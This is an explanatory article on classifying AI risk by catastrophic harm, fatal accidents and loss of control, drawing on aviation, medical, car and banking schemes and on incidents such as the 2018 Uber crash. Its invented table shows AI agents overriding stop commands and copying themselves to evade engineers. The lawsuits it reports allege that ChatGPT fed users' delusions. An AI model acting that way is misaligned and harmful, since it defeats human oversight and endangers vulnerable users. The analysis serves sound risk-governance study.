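# Catastrophic risk, fatal accidents and loss of control as categories for classifying AI risk

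## What a risk classification sorts, and by what

A risk classification sorts things that could cause harm into groups so that regulators, companies and engineers can treat each group differently. Aviation, medicine, car-making and banking have long had such systems, and each field grades software largely by the job it does there. Since about 2023, researchers, legislators and AI companies have added categories for advanced artificial intelligence that cut across those fields. The three that recur are catastrophic risk, fatal accidents and loss of control. They describe different kinds of thing, although people often list them as if they were grades on one scale. These differences make the laws and company policies that rely on the categories hard to compare.

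### Harm, hazard and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

The guide splits probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For an AI tool that suggests drug doses to nurses, the hazard is the tool's tendency to occasionally produce a wrong dose. Exposure depends on how many patients' doses pass through the tool. The hazardous event is a wrong dose appearing on the screen, and whether it harms a patient depends on, for instance, whether a pharmacist checks it. A hospital can lower the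 risk by adding that check without changing the software, so a grade for the software only partly reflects the risk to patients.

OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, describes a severity scale that runs from effects treatable with first aid to long-term illness or death. On a scale of this type, one death and a thousand deaths both get the top grade.

A common way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths per year is the same:

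0.1 × 1 = 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1

By this measure the two deserve equal attention, but there are reasons to separate them. A larger disaster may overwhelm hospitals and emergency services that would easily cope with one casualty, and nobody can estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 from past experience, because there is hardly any. Creating a category for catastrophic risk means deciding to sort by severity first and to take small probabilities seriously. How severe a harm must be to qualify is partly a question of values. Similarly, for risk in general, ISO/IEC's guide defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society.

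### What follows from a grade

Classifying systems by risk is useful only if the class affects how they are treated, mostly by settling which duties apply, who supervises and what must be reported. Software that draws up a hospital's cleaning rota needs little of this. For the dosing tool, a regulator might demand test results before sale, keep the power to withdraw it, and require the manufacturer to report any death. Grading the rota software like the dosing tool wastes money and inspectors' time. If the dosing tool is graded too low, patients are left with a tool that nobody outside the manufacturer has examined.

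### The unit of classification

Anyone grading a risk has to choose a unit of classification, which is the thing that receives the grade. It can be a use, a system, a model, a developer or an event. The choice matters a great deal for a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and which companies can build into many products. It hardly matters for a device with only one use, such as a pacemaker.

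The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al.) distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained program at the core of a system, and a system joins one or more models to other parts such as a chat window, a content filter or web access. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

Three organisations might use the same general-purpose model. A hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes and suggest doses. A bank uses it to score loan applications. The model's developer uses it to write and run code for training its successor, and gives it access to a large share of the company's computers.

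- With the use as the unit, the hospital and the bank each get a grade from their own regulator. The laboratory belongs to no such sector and has no customer, so it may get no grade at all. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know particularly little about systems that AI companies use only internally.
- With the system as the unit, the hospital's version, with its own filters and data, gets a grade separate from the bank's.
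- With the model as the unit, one grade covers all three places, including the laboratory. That grade hides the difference between a clumsy summary and a lethal dose.
- With the developer as the unit, a regulator looks at the company's conduct as a whole.

An event can be the unit as well, but only once something has happened.

For the most capable AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer to classify developers. The rules would apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research, or on computing power, exceeds a set amount. One reason they give is that some dangers, such as a company mishandling secret algorithms or failing to watch for sabotage by its own staff, have little to do with the properties of any one model. They add that dangerous properties would probably arise during training, when they are hardest to detect.

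A few weeks earlier, a working group convened by California's governor had taken the opposite view. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group warned that thresholds based on a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, could miss important companies. The warning applies less to research spending than to headcount, since building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It still applies somewhat, because a company with a modest budget can get much of the way to a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the stronger one's outputs.

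### Frontier models and training compute

Lawmakers who choose the model as their unit need a way to identify the models that matter. These are usually called frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, instead referred to "dual-use foundation models", and the EU's AI Act refers to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats these phrases as attempts at a similar category, but warns that they are not synonyms.

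"Among the most capable" is hard to turn into a legal test, because nobody can examine a model's abilities before the model exists. Lawmakers have therefore turned to training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, and proposals often set the threshold at 10²⁶. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, this measure is attractive because it correlates with capability, it is a plain number, developers know it early, and outsiders can verify it. But compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute on its own is a "very imperfect" proxy for risk.

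Later developments have weakened the case for the 10²⁶ training-compute line. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers and does better the more computing power it gets while answering. The smaller o1-mini very probably fell below the line, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan report that it could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that, with enough computing power at the time of use, a model below the line might match models above it, though it also notes that many of the techniques then in use stopped yielding gains after a point. The paper considers adding a lower line, at 10²⁴ for instance, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long computation. It is also unclear whether the training total should include failed runs or the compute used to generate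 artificial training data.

Compute and capability are still linked, though. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares raw models, which have been through only the first stage of training, with versions that developers had trained further for practical use. Across families of raw models, more compute often did not bring higher accuracy. The upper limit of what models achieved after further training rose with compute much more consistently. Compute therefore seems to be a better guide to how capable developers can make a model than to how well any given version performs. That suits its limited role in *Training Compute Thresholds*, which proposes using compute to select models for closer examination and choosing safeguards based on the results.

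### How the three categories differ

A risk counts as catastrophic because of how much harm it could cause, whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or a slow accumulation of smaller failures. The threshold varies so much between schemes that the term means little unless writers say which scheme they are using. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example, while a California law sets the threshold at 50 casualties.

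A fatal accident is an event in which at least one person dies and nobody intended the death, so the category depends on both the outcome and the kind of cause. If a poisoner uses a chatbot's advice to kill 400 people, the deaths far exceed California's threshold for catastrophic risk, but the event is not an accident because the poisoner meant to kill.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or stop an AI system, whatever the system is doing. Definitions differ on whether the loss has to be permanent. Loss of control doesn't have to harm anyone, just as a car rolling across an empty field with no driver is out of control even if it hits no one.

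The categories sort events by different properties, so one event can belong to several of them. The four events in the table below are invented, and any event with at least 100 deaths counts as catastrophic here.

| Event | Catastrophic harm | Fatal accident | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update makes a dosing tool in 200 hospitals overstate doses. Overnight 300 patients die. Every hospital that tries to switch the tool off succeeds at once. | Yes | Yes | No |
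| An AI agent that runs a factory's ventilation overrides the operators' stop command for ten minutes. One worker suffocates. | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system that balances a power grid in midwinter rejects its operators' commands for four days. The cold kills 600 people. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI agents in a developer's laboratory copy themselves onto spare machines in the company's own data centre. For nine days engineers cannot find and stop all the copies. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. | No | No | Yes |

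Some of these answers depend on how "loss of control" is defined. People eventually regained control in the factory, on the grid and in the laboratory, so anyone who reserves the term for a permanent loss would answer "no" in every row of the last column. The ventilation agent's override of a command can look deliberate, but the worker's death still counts as a fatal accident because the definition depends on people's intentions, and no person intended the death.

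A scheme that counted only deaths would record the laboratory event as zero. The argument for including it anyway is based on the risk from what the copies might have done in those nine days.

### Grading a risk and grading an event

The table sorts events that have already happened, so the deaths can be counted. Most duties in a risk classification apply earlier, when harm is only a probability. Perset and Aranda (2024) base their terms on this difference in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, which they wrote for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, to prepare a common system for reporting. They define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Their list of harms is longer than ISO/IEC's and includes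 disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human rights.

Near misses count as hazards in this vocabulary. The laboratory event harmed nobody, so it would be a hazard and would not appear in a register limited to incidents, however much it alarmed the engineers.

These sources use the word "hazard" differently. ISO/IEC uses it to mean a source of harm, such as a bare wire. Perset and Aranda also apply it to events, such as somebody almost touching the wire. For most of the catastrophic risks he examines, Chin treats a model's capabilities as the hazard, so a model that could help design a pathogen is hazardous even if nobody has asked it to.

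People who grade a risk in advance also have different evidence from those who grade an event afterwards. Assessors have test results, scenarios and proxies such as training compute, while investigators have facts about the event and argue mostly about causes and intentions. The two grades can differ without either being mistaken, because a tool with a well-founded low grade may still kill someone.

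A record without catastrophes does not prove that a high risk grade was wrong. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 per cent. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 99.9 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe are likely in both cases, so they are weak evidence about which figure is right. Frequent harms show up in records sooner. If a dosing tool killed one patient in every thousand, a large hospital could detect it fairly soon, provided somebody was looking. For rare and very large harms, near misses are among the few observations that can change an estimate before the harm occurs, which is a reason to collect reports of events like the nine days in the laboratory even though nobody was hurt.

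## How aviation, medicine, cars and banking grade risk

The schemes for grading risk in aviation, medicine, car-making and banking rely on facts about those sectors' products that may not hold for a general-purpose model. The way each scheme grades risk shows which facts these are.

### Aircraft

A company that wants to sell a large passenger aircraft in the United States must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that dangerous failures of the aircraft's systems will be rare enough. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to do this. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and grade each "failure condition" by its effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it.

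| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
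| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

In aviation, the severity of a failure determines how probable it is allowed to be. "Catastrophic" starts at two deaths, far below the several million in Chin's example of a catastrophic AI risk. A failure that kills one passenger but leaves the aircraft able to land may count only as "hazardous".

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly 10 per cent of them. They concluded that all of Concorde's catastrophic system failures together should occur less than once in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to prove this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and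 gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Suppose that 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours. A failure condition with exactly the maximum allowed probability would occur 0.09 times on average, so probably never. A hundred such conditions would produce about nine accidents. The FAA has kept these probability limits because aircraft designed with them, and with the other rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not treat the limits as targets for the accident rate.

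Another rule is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. A calculation showing that a failure is improbable is not enough if experience indicates that it can happen.

Failure rates suit parts that wear out, such as pumps and relays, but software fails because of mistakes in its specification or code. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for a complex system, since nobody can determine all its possible states. Manufacturers can then use "development assurance", which means writing down the requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The worse the possible effect of a fault, the more rigorous this work has to be. Passenger entertainment systems need much less of it because their failure should have no effect on safety. Their makers mainly have to show that the equipment cannot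 start a fire, give anyone a shock or interfere with more important systems.

### Medical devices and medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted about 1,700 generic types of medical device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*, based on how much control it needs to ensure that they are safe and effective. Baseline legal requirements apply to all three classes, and Class II adds special controls. The maker of a Class I or II device generally has to notify the FDA before selling it and show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, unless the device is exempt. Class III devices normally need the FDA's approval before sale. According to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, Class III covers only implants, devices that sustain or support life, and devices with a potential unreasonable risk of illness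 or injury.

A new kind of device falls into Class III by default. The FDA can instead place it in Class I or II through a procedure called De Novo, and makers of later devices can then use it as their point of comparison.

The class depends on what the manufacturer intends the device to do. A scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue, and a label that adds "for making incisions in the cornea" makes the use more specific. A company can also convey the intended use orally while selling the product.

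Software is hard to grade by physical type because the same computer can run a diary app or a diagnostic program. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, therefore proposed a grid for software that does a medical job without being part of a physical device. In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the software's category depends on the patient's condition and the role of the software's output. Category IV is for software with the highest impact. The grid has no legal force of its own.

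| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Under IMDRF's definitions, software "treats or diagnoses" if somebody will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" care if its output will not trigger action in the near term. IMDRF puts software that analyses scans of acute stroke patients to decide their treatment in Category IV. An app that listens for interrupted breathing and wakes the sleeper is in Category III, and software that stores blood-pressure readings for a doctor to review later is in Category I.

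The hospital dosing tool from the previous section would probably count as driving care because it helps staff use medicines safely. It would then fall in Category III for patients in critical condition and Category II for those in serious condition. If its maker claims both uses, the higher category applies.

IMDRF's categories have a weakness: they depend on the patient's illness and the role of the software's output, and reflect the damage from a wrong output only indirectly. In one of IMDRF's examples, a calculator that works out mealtime insulin doses for diabetics is in Category II because it aids treatment of a condition that is not normally urgent. Yet a large overdose of insulin can kill somebody whose diabetes was stable an hour earlier. Other factors that affect safety, such as the strength of the clinical evidence or the transparency of the software's method, do not change the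 category.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the grid and covers a wider range of software. It advises manufacturers to state the intended use specifically and avoid open-ended language. It also treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts.

### Cars

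Carmakers grade the hazards of electronic systems with ISO 26262, an international standard that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes as voluntary. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rate three things. The percentages below are rough guides from the standard.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Survival uncertain, or death | – |
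| Exposure (E) to the situation | Very low | Under 1% of driving time | 1–10% of driving time | Over 10% of driving time |
| Controllability (C) | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm | At least 90% could | Fewer than 90% could | – |

The three ratings together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard uses a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A hazard with a lower total needs only ordinary quality management. If any rating is zero, the hazard gets no safety level.

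Automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane, makes a convenient example. Analysts working for NHTSA have followed the opening phase of ISO 26262 for a generic system of this kind. The ratings here are illustrative. Suppose the system suddenly steers towards oncoming traffic at 100 kilometres an hour:

- A collision could kill, so severity is 3.
- The car spends more than a tenth of its driving time on roads of this kind, so exposure is 4.
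- Most drivers could not correct the steering in time, so controllability is 3.

The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, and the grade is D. If the designers limit the steering force so that at least 90 per cent of drivers could hold the car in its lane, the controllability score falls to 2 and the grade to C. The grade therefore depends partly on how well drivers can respond. This becomes a problem if drivers stop paying attention because the system usually works, and engineers cannot rely on a driver's response at all in a driverless car.

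The grade doesn't depend on the probability of the malfunction, which is used afterwards as a design target. For random hardware faults at grade D, the standard suggests a target of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. For software, a higher grade mostly means stricter development and testing methods, much as in aviation. The number of cars doesn't affect the grade either, so a faulty update that reaches a million cars overnight has the same grade as a fault in one prototype if the hazard in each car is the same.

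ISO 26262 also doesn't cover harm caused by systems that are working as designed. For example, a camera system can mistake a pale lorry for the sky without any part failing. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. NHTSA compared the two approaches using a system that drives itself on motorways and hands control back to a person when necessary. ISO 21448 is arguably more relevant to AI, since an AI system can misjudge a scene even when every component works.

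### Banks

The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) ranks models by materiality. Bankers have long used "model" to mean a statistical or economic method that turns data into estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance on 17 April 2026 with two other banking regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on managing the risks of these models.

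Materiality has two parts, exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and the bank can sometimes measure it by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others.

A bank might have three models. One estimates defaults on $40 billion of mortgages, so both its exposure and its purpose make it material. Another calculates how much capital the bank must hold against a small portfolio. Its exposure is low, but its purpose may still make it material. The third forecasts how many lunches the staff canteen will sell, and the bank may reasonably do little more than list it and watch for changes in its use. There is no formula for combining exposure and purpose, and no fixed set of grades, so two banks can grade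 similar models differently.

The overall risk also depends on the model's inherent risk, which is higher when the model is complex, uses poor data or relies on many assumptions. Even an accurate model can be risky if people misuse it. Banks should also assess models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions and go wrong at the same time.

The banking guidance uses "model risk" to mean the potential for adverse financial consequences, so it has no scale of injuries or deaths. That is reasonable for pricing loans, but "high risk" therefore means something almost entirely different at a bank than in a hospital.

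The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

### What the schemes take for granted

Each scheme starts from a stated purpose. Manufacturers state what a medical device is for, engineers define what a car's system is for before they look for hazards, and the Federal Reserve recommends starting a model's development with a clear statement of purpose. Once the purpose is clear, assessors know which errors matter. If a developer said that a general-purpose AI model is meant to help people with whatever they ask, almost any error would matter, and IMDRF advises against such open-ended language.

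The safety schemes for aircraft and cars also rely on a list of hazards that engineers can more or less complete. An aircraft's flap, for example, can move when it shouldn't, fail to move, or move by the wrong amount. The assumption of 100 catastrophic conditions makes sense only for machines whose failures can be listed this way. A model that writes text and code can go wrong in far more ways. Development assurance doesn't remove the difficulty, because it depends on written requirements that somebody can trace through to the design, and developers don't write a requirement for each ability a language model gains from training on enormous amounts of text.

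Measuring exposure and failure rates is a further difficulty. Engineers often make a system safer by adding a backup, and the benefit depends on the two failing independently. Suppose that each of two channels fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is below the FAA's ceiling for catastrophic failures. Now suppose that one failure in every hundred has a cause that affects both channels. The chance of losing both is then at least:

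10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷

This is a hundred times the ceiling. Two copies of the same language model may well make the same mistake when given the same unusual question. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent, so a second copy would not satisfy the rule against catastrophic single failures, even if each copy had an excellent record. People's questions also change, so a failure rate from one month's use may not hold for the next.

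Regulators can sometimes set safety requirements without a probability, however. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from its probability rules and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Emergency evacuations have so many possible causes that the FAA could not define suitable scenarios for calculating how often this equipment would fail when needed. A similar approach to AI would start with safeguards that work against many kinds of error, without waiting for a trustworthy failure rate.

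Finally, the schemes depend on somebody having authority over the product, and the grades don't reflect how much that authority varies. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and the FDA can refuse to approve a Class III device. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, but NHTSA can order recalls afterwards. Bank regulators supervise the bank, which may have bought its model from a vendor. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that the vendor may not share the code, data or method, but still expects the principles of model risk management to apply.

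### One general-purpose model under four schemes

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose language model and companies in all four sectors build products on it. The grades below are the likely ones under the schemes as written.

| Sector | Product built on the model | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Chatbot on passengers' screens | No safety effect, if isolated from flight systems |
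| Aviation | Assistant that tells pilots how to handle an engine fire | Hazardous or catastrophic, depending on what wrong advice could cause |
| Medicine | Tool that suggests doses in intensive care | IMDRF Category III |
| Medicine | General chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use | None |
| Cars | Voice control for music | Quality management only |
| Cars | System that steers on motorways | D, if drivers could not correct a dangerous error |
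| Banking | Tool that scores loan applications by generating a written assessment | None, because the 2026 guidance excludes generative AI |

Every grade in the table applies to a finished product or one of its functions. The model is the same in all seven rows, and no scheme grades the model separately.

In aviation, grading the pilots' assistant is easier than meeting the requirements that follow from the grade. Its manufacturer could argue that pilots will notice bad advice, but the FAA considers it currently infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors. The agency lets a safety analysis count on a crew's corrective action only if the pilots can recognise the problem and deal with it without excessive work. Pilots' response to a fluent but wrong instruction during an engine fire could fail that test. In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI in aviation, which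 distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. The roadmap is a plan for developing approval methods and does not replace the existing safety requirements.

The categories in the medical rows depend heavily on how the manufacturer describes its product. IMDRF defines intended use as the manufacturer's objective intent, as reflected in its specifications, instructions and other information. If a developer offers a chatbot for general conversation, the software may stay outside the grid, even though some users will ask it about their medicines. If a company sells the same model for diagnosing strokes, the product would fall in Category IV. If the company claimed every medical use, the rule for multiple uses would also put the product in Category IV, even when a doctor used it only to look up old blood-pressure readings.

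The FDA still treats such software as devices with particular intended uses. In November 2024 its Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting to devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A year later the committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health.

ISO 26262 gives a clear grade for malfunctions in a car that steers itself. Much of the danger from a language model, though, would come from misjudgements without any malfunction, which ISO 21448 covers. Both standards are voluntary, so a maker's decision to apply them matters more for cars than in aviation.

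Banking regulators have been the most explicit about excluding newer AI. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies leave generative AI, and "agentic" AI that can carry out tasks by itself, out of the 2026 guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", though the guidance still covers older kinds of AI. A bank must still choose suitable controls for the excluded systems through its general risk management, so the loan tool in the table is supervised even though it has no grade. KPMG (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, reported in April that the agencies expected to ask the public for information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI. For now, a bank may have a detailed procedure for a simple model that predicts loan defaults but no dedicated guidance for a more complicated product that does a similar job.

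A defect in the underlying language model could affect several of these products at once, but none of the four schemes adds the consequences together. The Federal Reserve considers how models might fail together only within a single bank. An aircraft manufacturer has to consider common causes of failure within an aircraft, but not in a hospital that uses the same language model. None of the schemes grades the developer's internal use of the model, because it gives regulators no product to examine.

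## Fatal accidents involving AI and how they are graded

Sector schemes mostly grade a product before it has hurt anyone. After a death, someone has to find out what happened and whether the product contributed, which is much easier for some AI systems than for others.

### A test car and a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at roughly 40 miles an hour, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case.

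Its investigators reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's records. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an imminent collision, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking to reduce false alarms. The employee had been looking at her phone for much of the trip.

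The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road. It listed contributing factors, including Uber's weak safety procedures, its poor supervision of test drivers and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In 2023 the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment.

This event is easy to classify as a fatal accident involving AI because Herzberg died, nobody intended her death, and an AI system was driving. A crash investigator could also grade it K on KABCO, an American scale that runs from K for a death to O for property damage only.

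Uber suspended its tests within nine days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, attribute responses like this to the structure of the industry, in which a few companies run identifiable fleets under government permits. Researchers can also compare crashes with distance driven, at least in California, where companies must report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. For December 2020 to November 2024, Abraham and colleagues compared 39 incidents from the public AI Incident Database with 23.4 million autonomous miles, which gives about 1.7 incidents per million miles. This rate is rough because some of the incidents happened outside California, but it helps to show whether the cars are becoming more dangerous or there are just more of them.

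### A murder-suicide and a chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had been talking to ChatGPT in the weeks before. Both estates have sued OpenAI, the chatbot's developer.

According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that enemies wanted to assassinate him. It also alleges that the chatbot convinced him his mother was trying to kill him, and that the deaths would not have happened without ChatGPT. The estate acknowledges in its complaint that Soelberg had divorced and struggled with alcohol.

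OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because Adams's estate had already sued in a California state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, partly because the suits raise different questions about causation. ChatGPT might have encouraged delusions that led Soelberg to kill his mother without causing his suicide, or the reverse. The state suit joined a group of similar cases. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Neither estate's suit appears to have reached trial, so ChatGPT's role in the two deaths remains an allegation.

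OpenAI's answer in an earlier case suggests how it may argue about causation. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in 2025. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and blamed, among other things, his misuse of the product. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also claimed Raine first had suicidal thoughts years before he used the chatbot. The logs OpenAI cited are under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading of them.

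A court may eventually settle some of this, but courts decide who is liable in a particular dispute. No agency investigates chatbots the way the NTSB investigates transport accidents. Such an agency would collect the logs, test the version of the model that the person used, and publish the causes so that other developers could fix similar faults. Police do investigate the deaths. In one of the other suits, over the suicide of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, the family says investigators identified prolonged exposure to AI-generated philosophical discussions as a contributing factor, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Even if the family's account is accurate, such an inquiry does not establish how the model behaves with other users.

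Full access to the chat logs would not make it obvious whether ChatGPT caused a user's suicide. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so many of them would die by suicide in any year even if the chatbot had no effect. A conversation about death may be a symptom of a crisis, a cause of it, or both. An investigator would want to compare people with similar histories who did and did not have such conversations, and OpenAI probably holds most of the data needed for this comparison.

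These deaths also don't fit well in the category of fatal accidents. Soelberg apparently meant to kill his mother, and people who die by suicide usually mean to die, so a category limited to unintended deaths excludes both, whatever the chatbot contributed. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* mentions a lawsuit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce her epilepsy medication. If the allegation is true, her death fits the category better, because it was an accident in the ordinary sense.

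### From incident to disaster

Under the OECD's definitions it doesn't matter whether anyone intended the harm. Perset and Aranda include harm from deliberate misuse and from uses that the developer never planned. They propose two steps above an ordinary AI incident:

- A serious AI incident involves a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.
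- An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

The Tempe crash was a serious incident. The deaths in Greenwich were a serious incident only if ChatGPT helped cause them, so people can still dispute causation even though the definition leaves out intent.

Perset and Aranda set no minimum number of deaths for a disaster, because they based their definition on those of the United Nations' disaster-reduction office and the Red Cross. Forty deaths could be a disaster on a small island with one clinic but might not be in London. An incident can be a series of events, and smaller incidents can add up to a serious one, so in principle many separate deaths linked to one chatbot could be a single incident. Perset and Aranda leave it to each jurisdiction to decide what is serious.

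Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that governments also have no agreed operational criteria for deciding when an incident in one country should concern other countries. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, they propose common criteria that would still let each country respond under its own laws.

### Reporting a death in the EU

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, quote it in full. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly has any of these results:

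- somebody dies or suffers serious damage to their health
- critical infrastructure is disrupted in a way that is both serious and irreversible
- somebody breaches EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

Under the EU AI Act, a single death makes an incident "serious", and the Act has no higher category corresponding to the OECD's "disaster". The Act's threshold for breaches of rights is lower than the OECD's, because the breach does not have to be serious.

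Reporting deadlines depend on the outcome. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or border control, report to national authorities within two to fifteen days, according to Jones Walker, a US law firm. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a number of days. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets deadlines in days for developers that sign it.

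| Type of incident | High-risk system, under the Act | General-purpose model with systemic risk, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Most other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These are maximum periods. For high-risk systems they start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and for general-purpose models when the developer learns that its model was involved. A provider that suspects its high-risk system caused a death must report it immediately, not wait until the tenth day. The deadlines cannot be used to rank harms, because a blackout has a shorter deadline than a death. They may reflect how quickly authorities need to act.

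The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main obligations on high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, those obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

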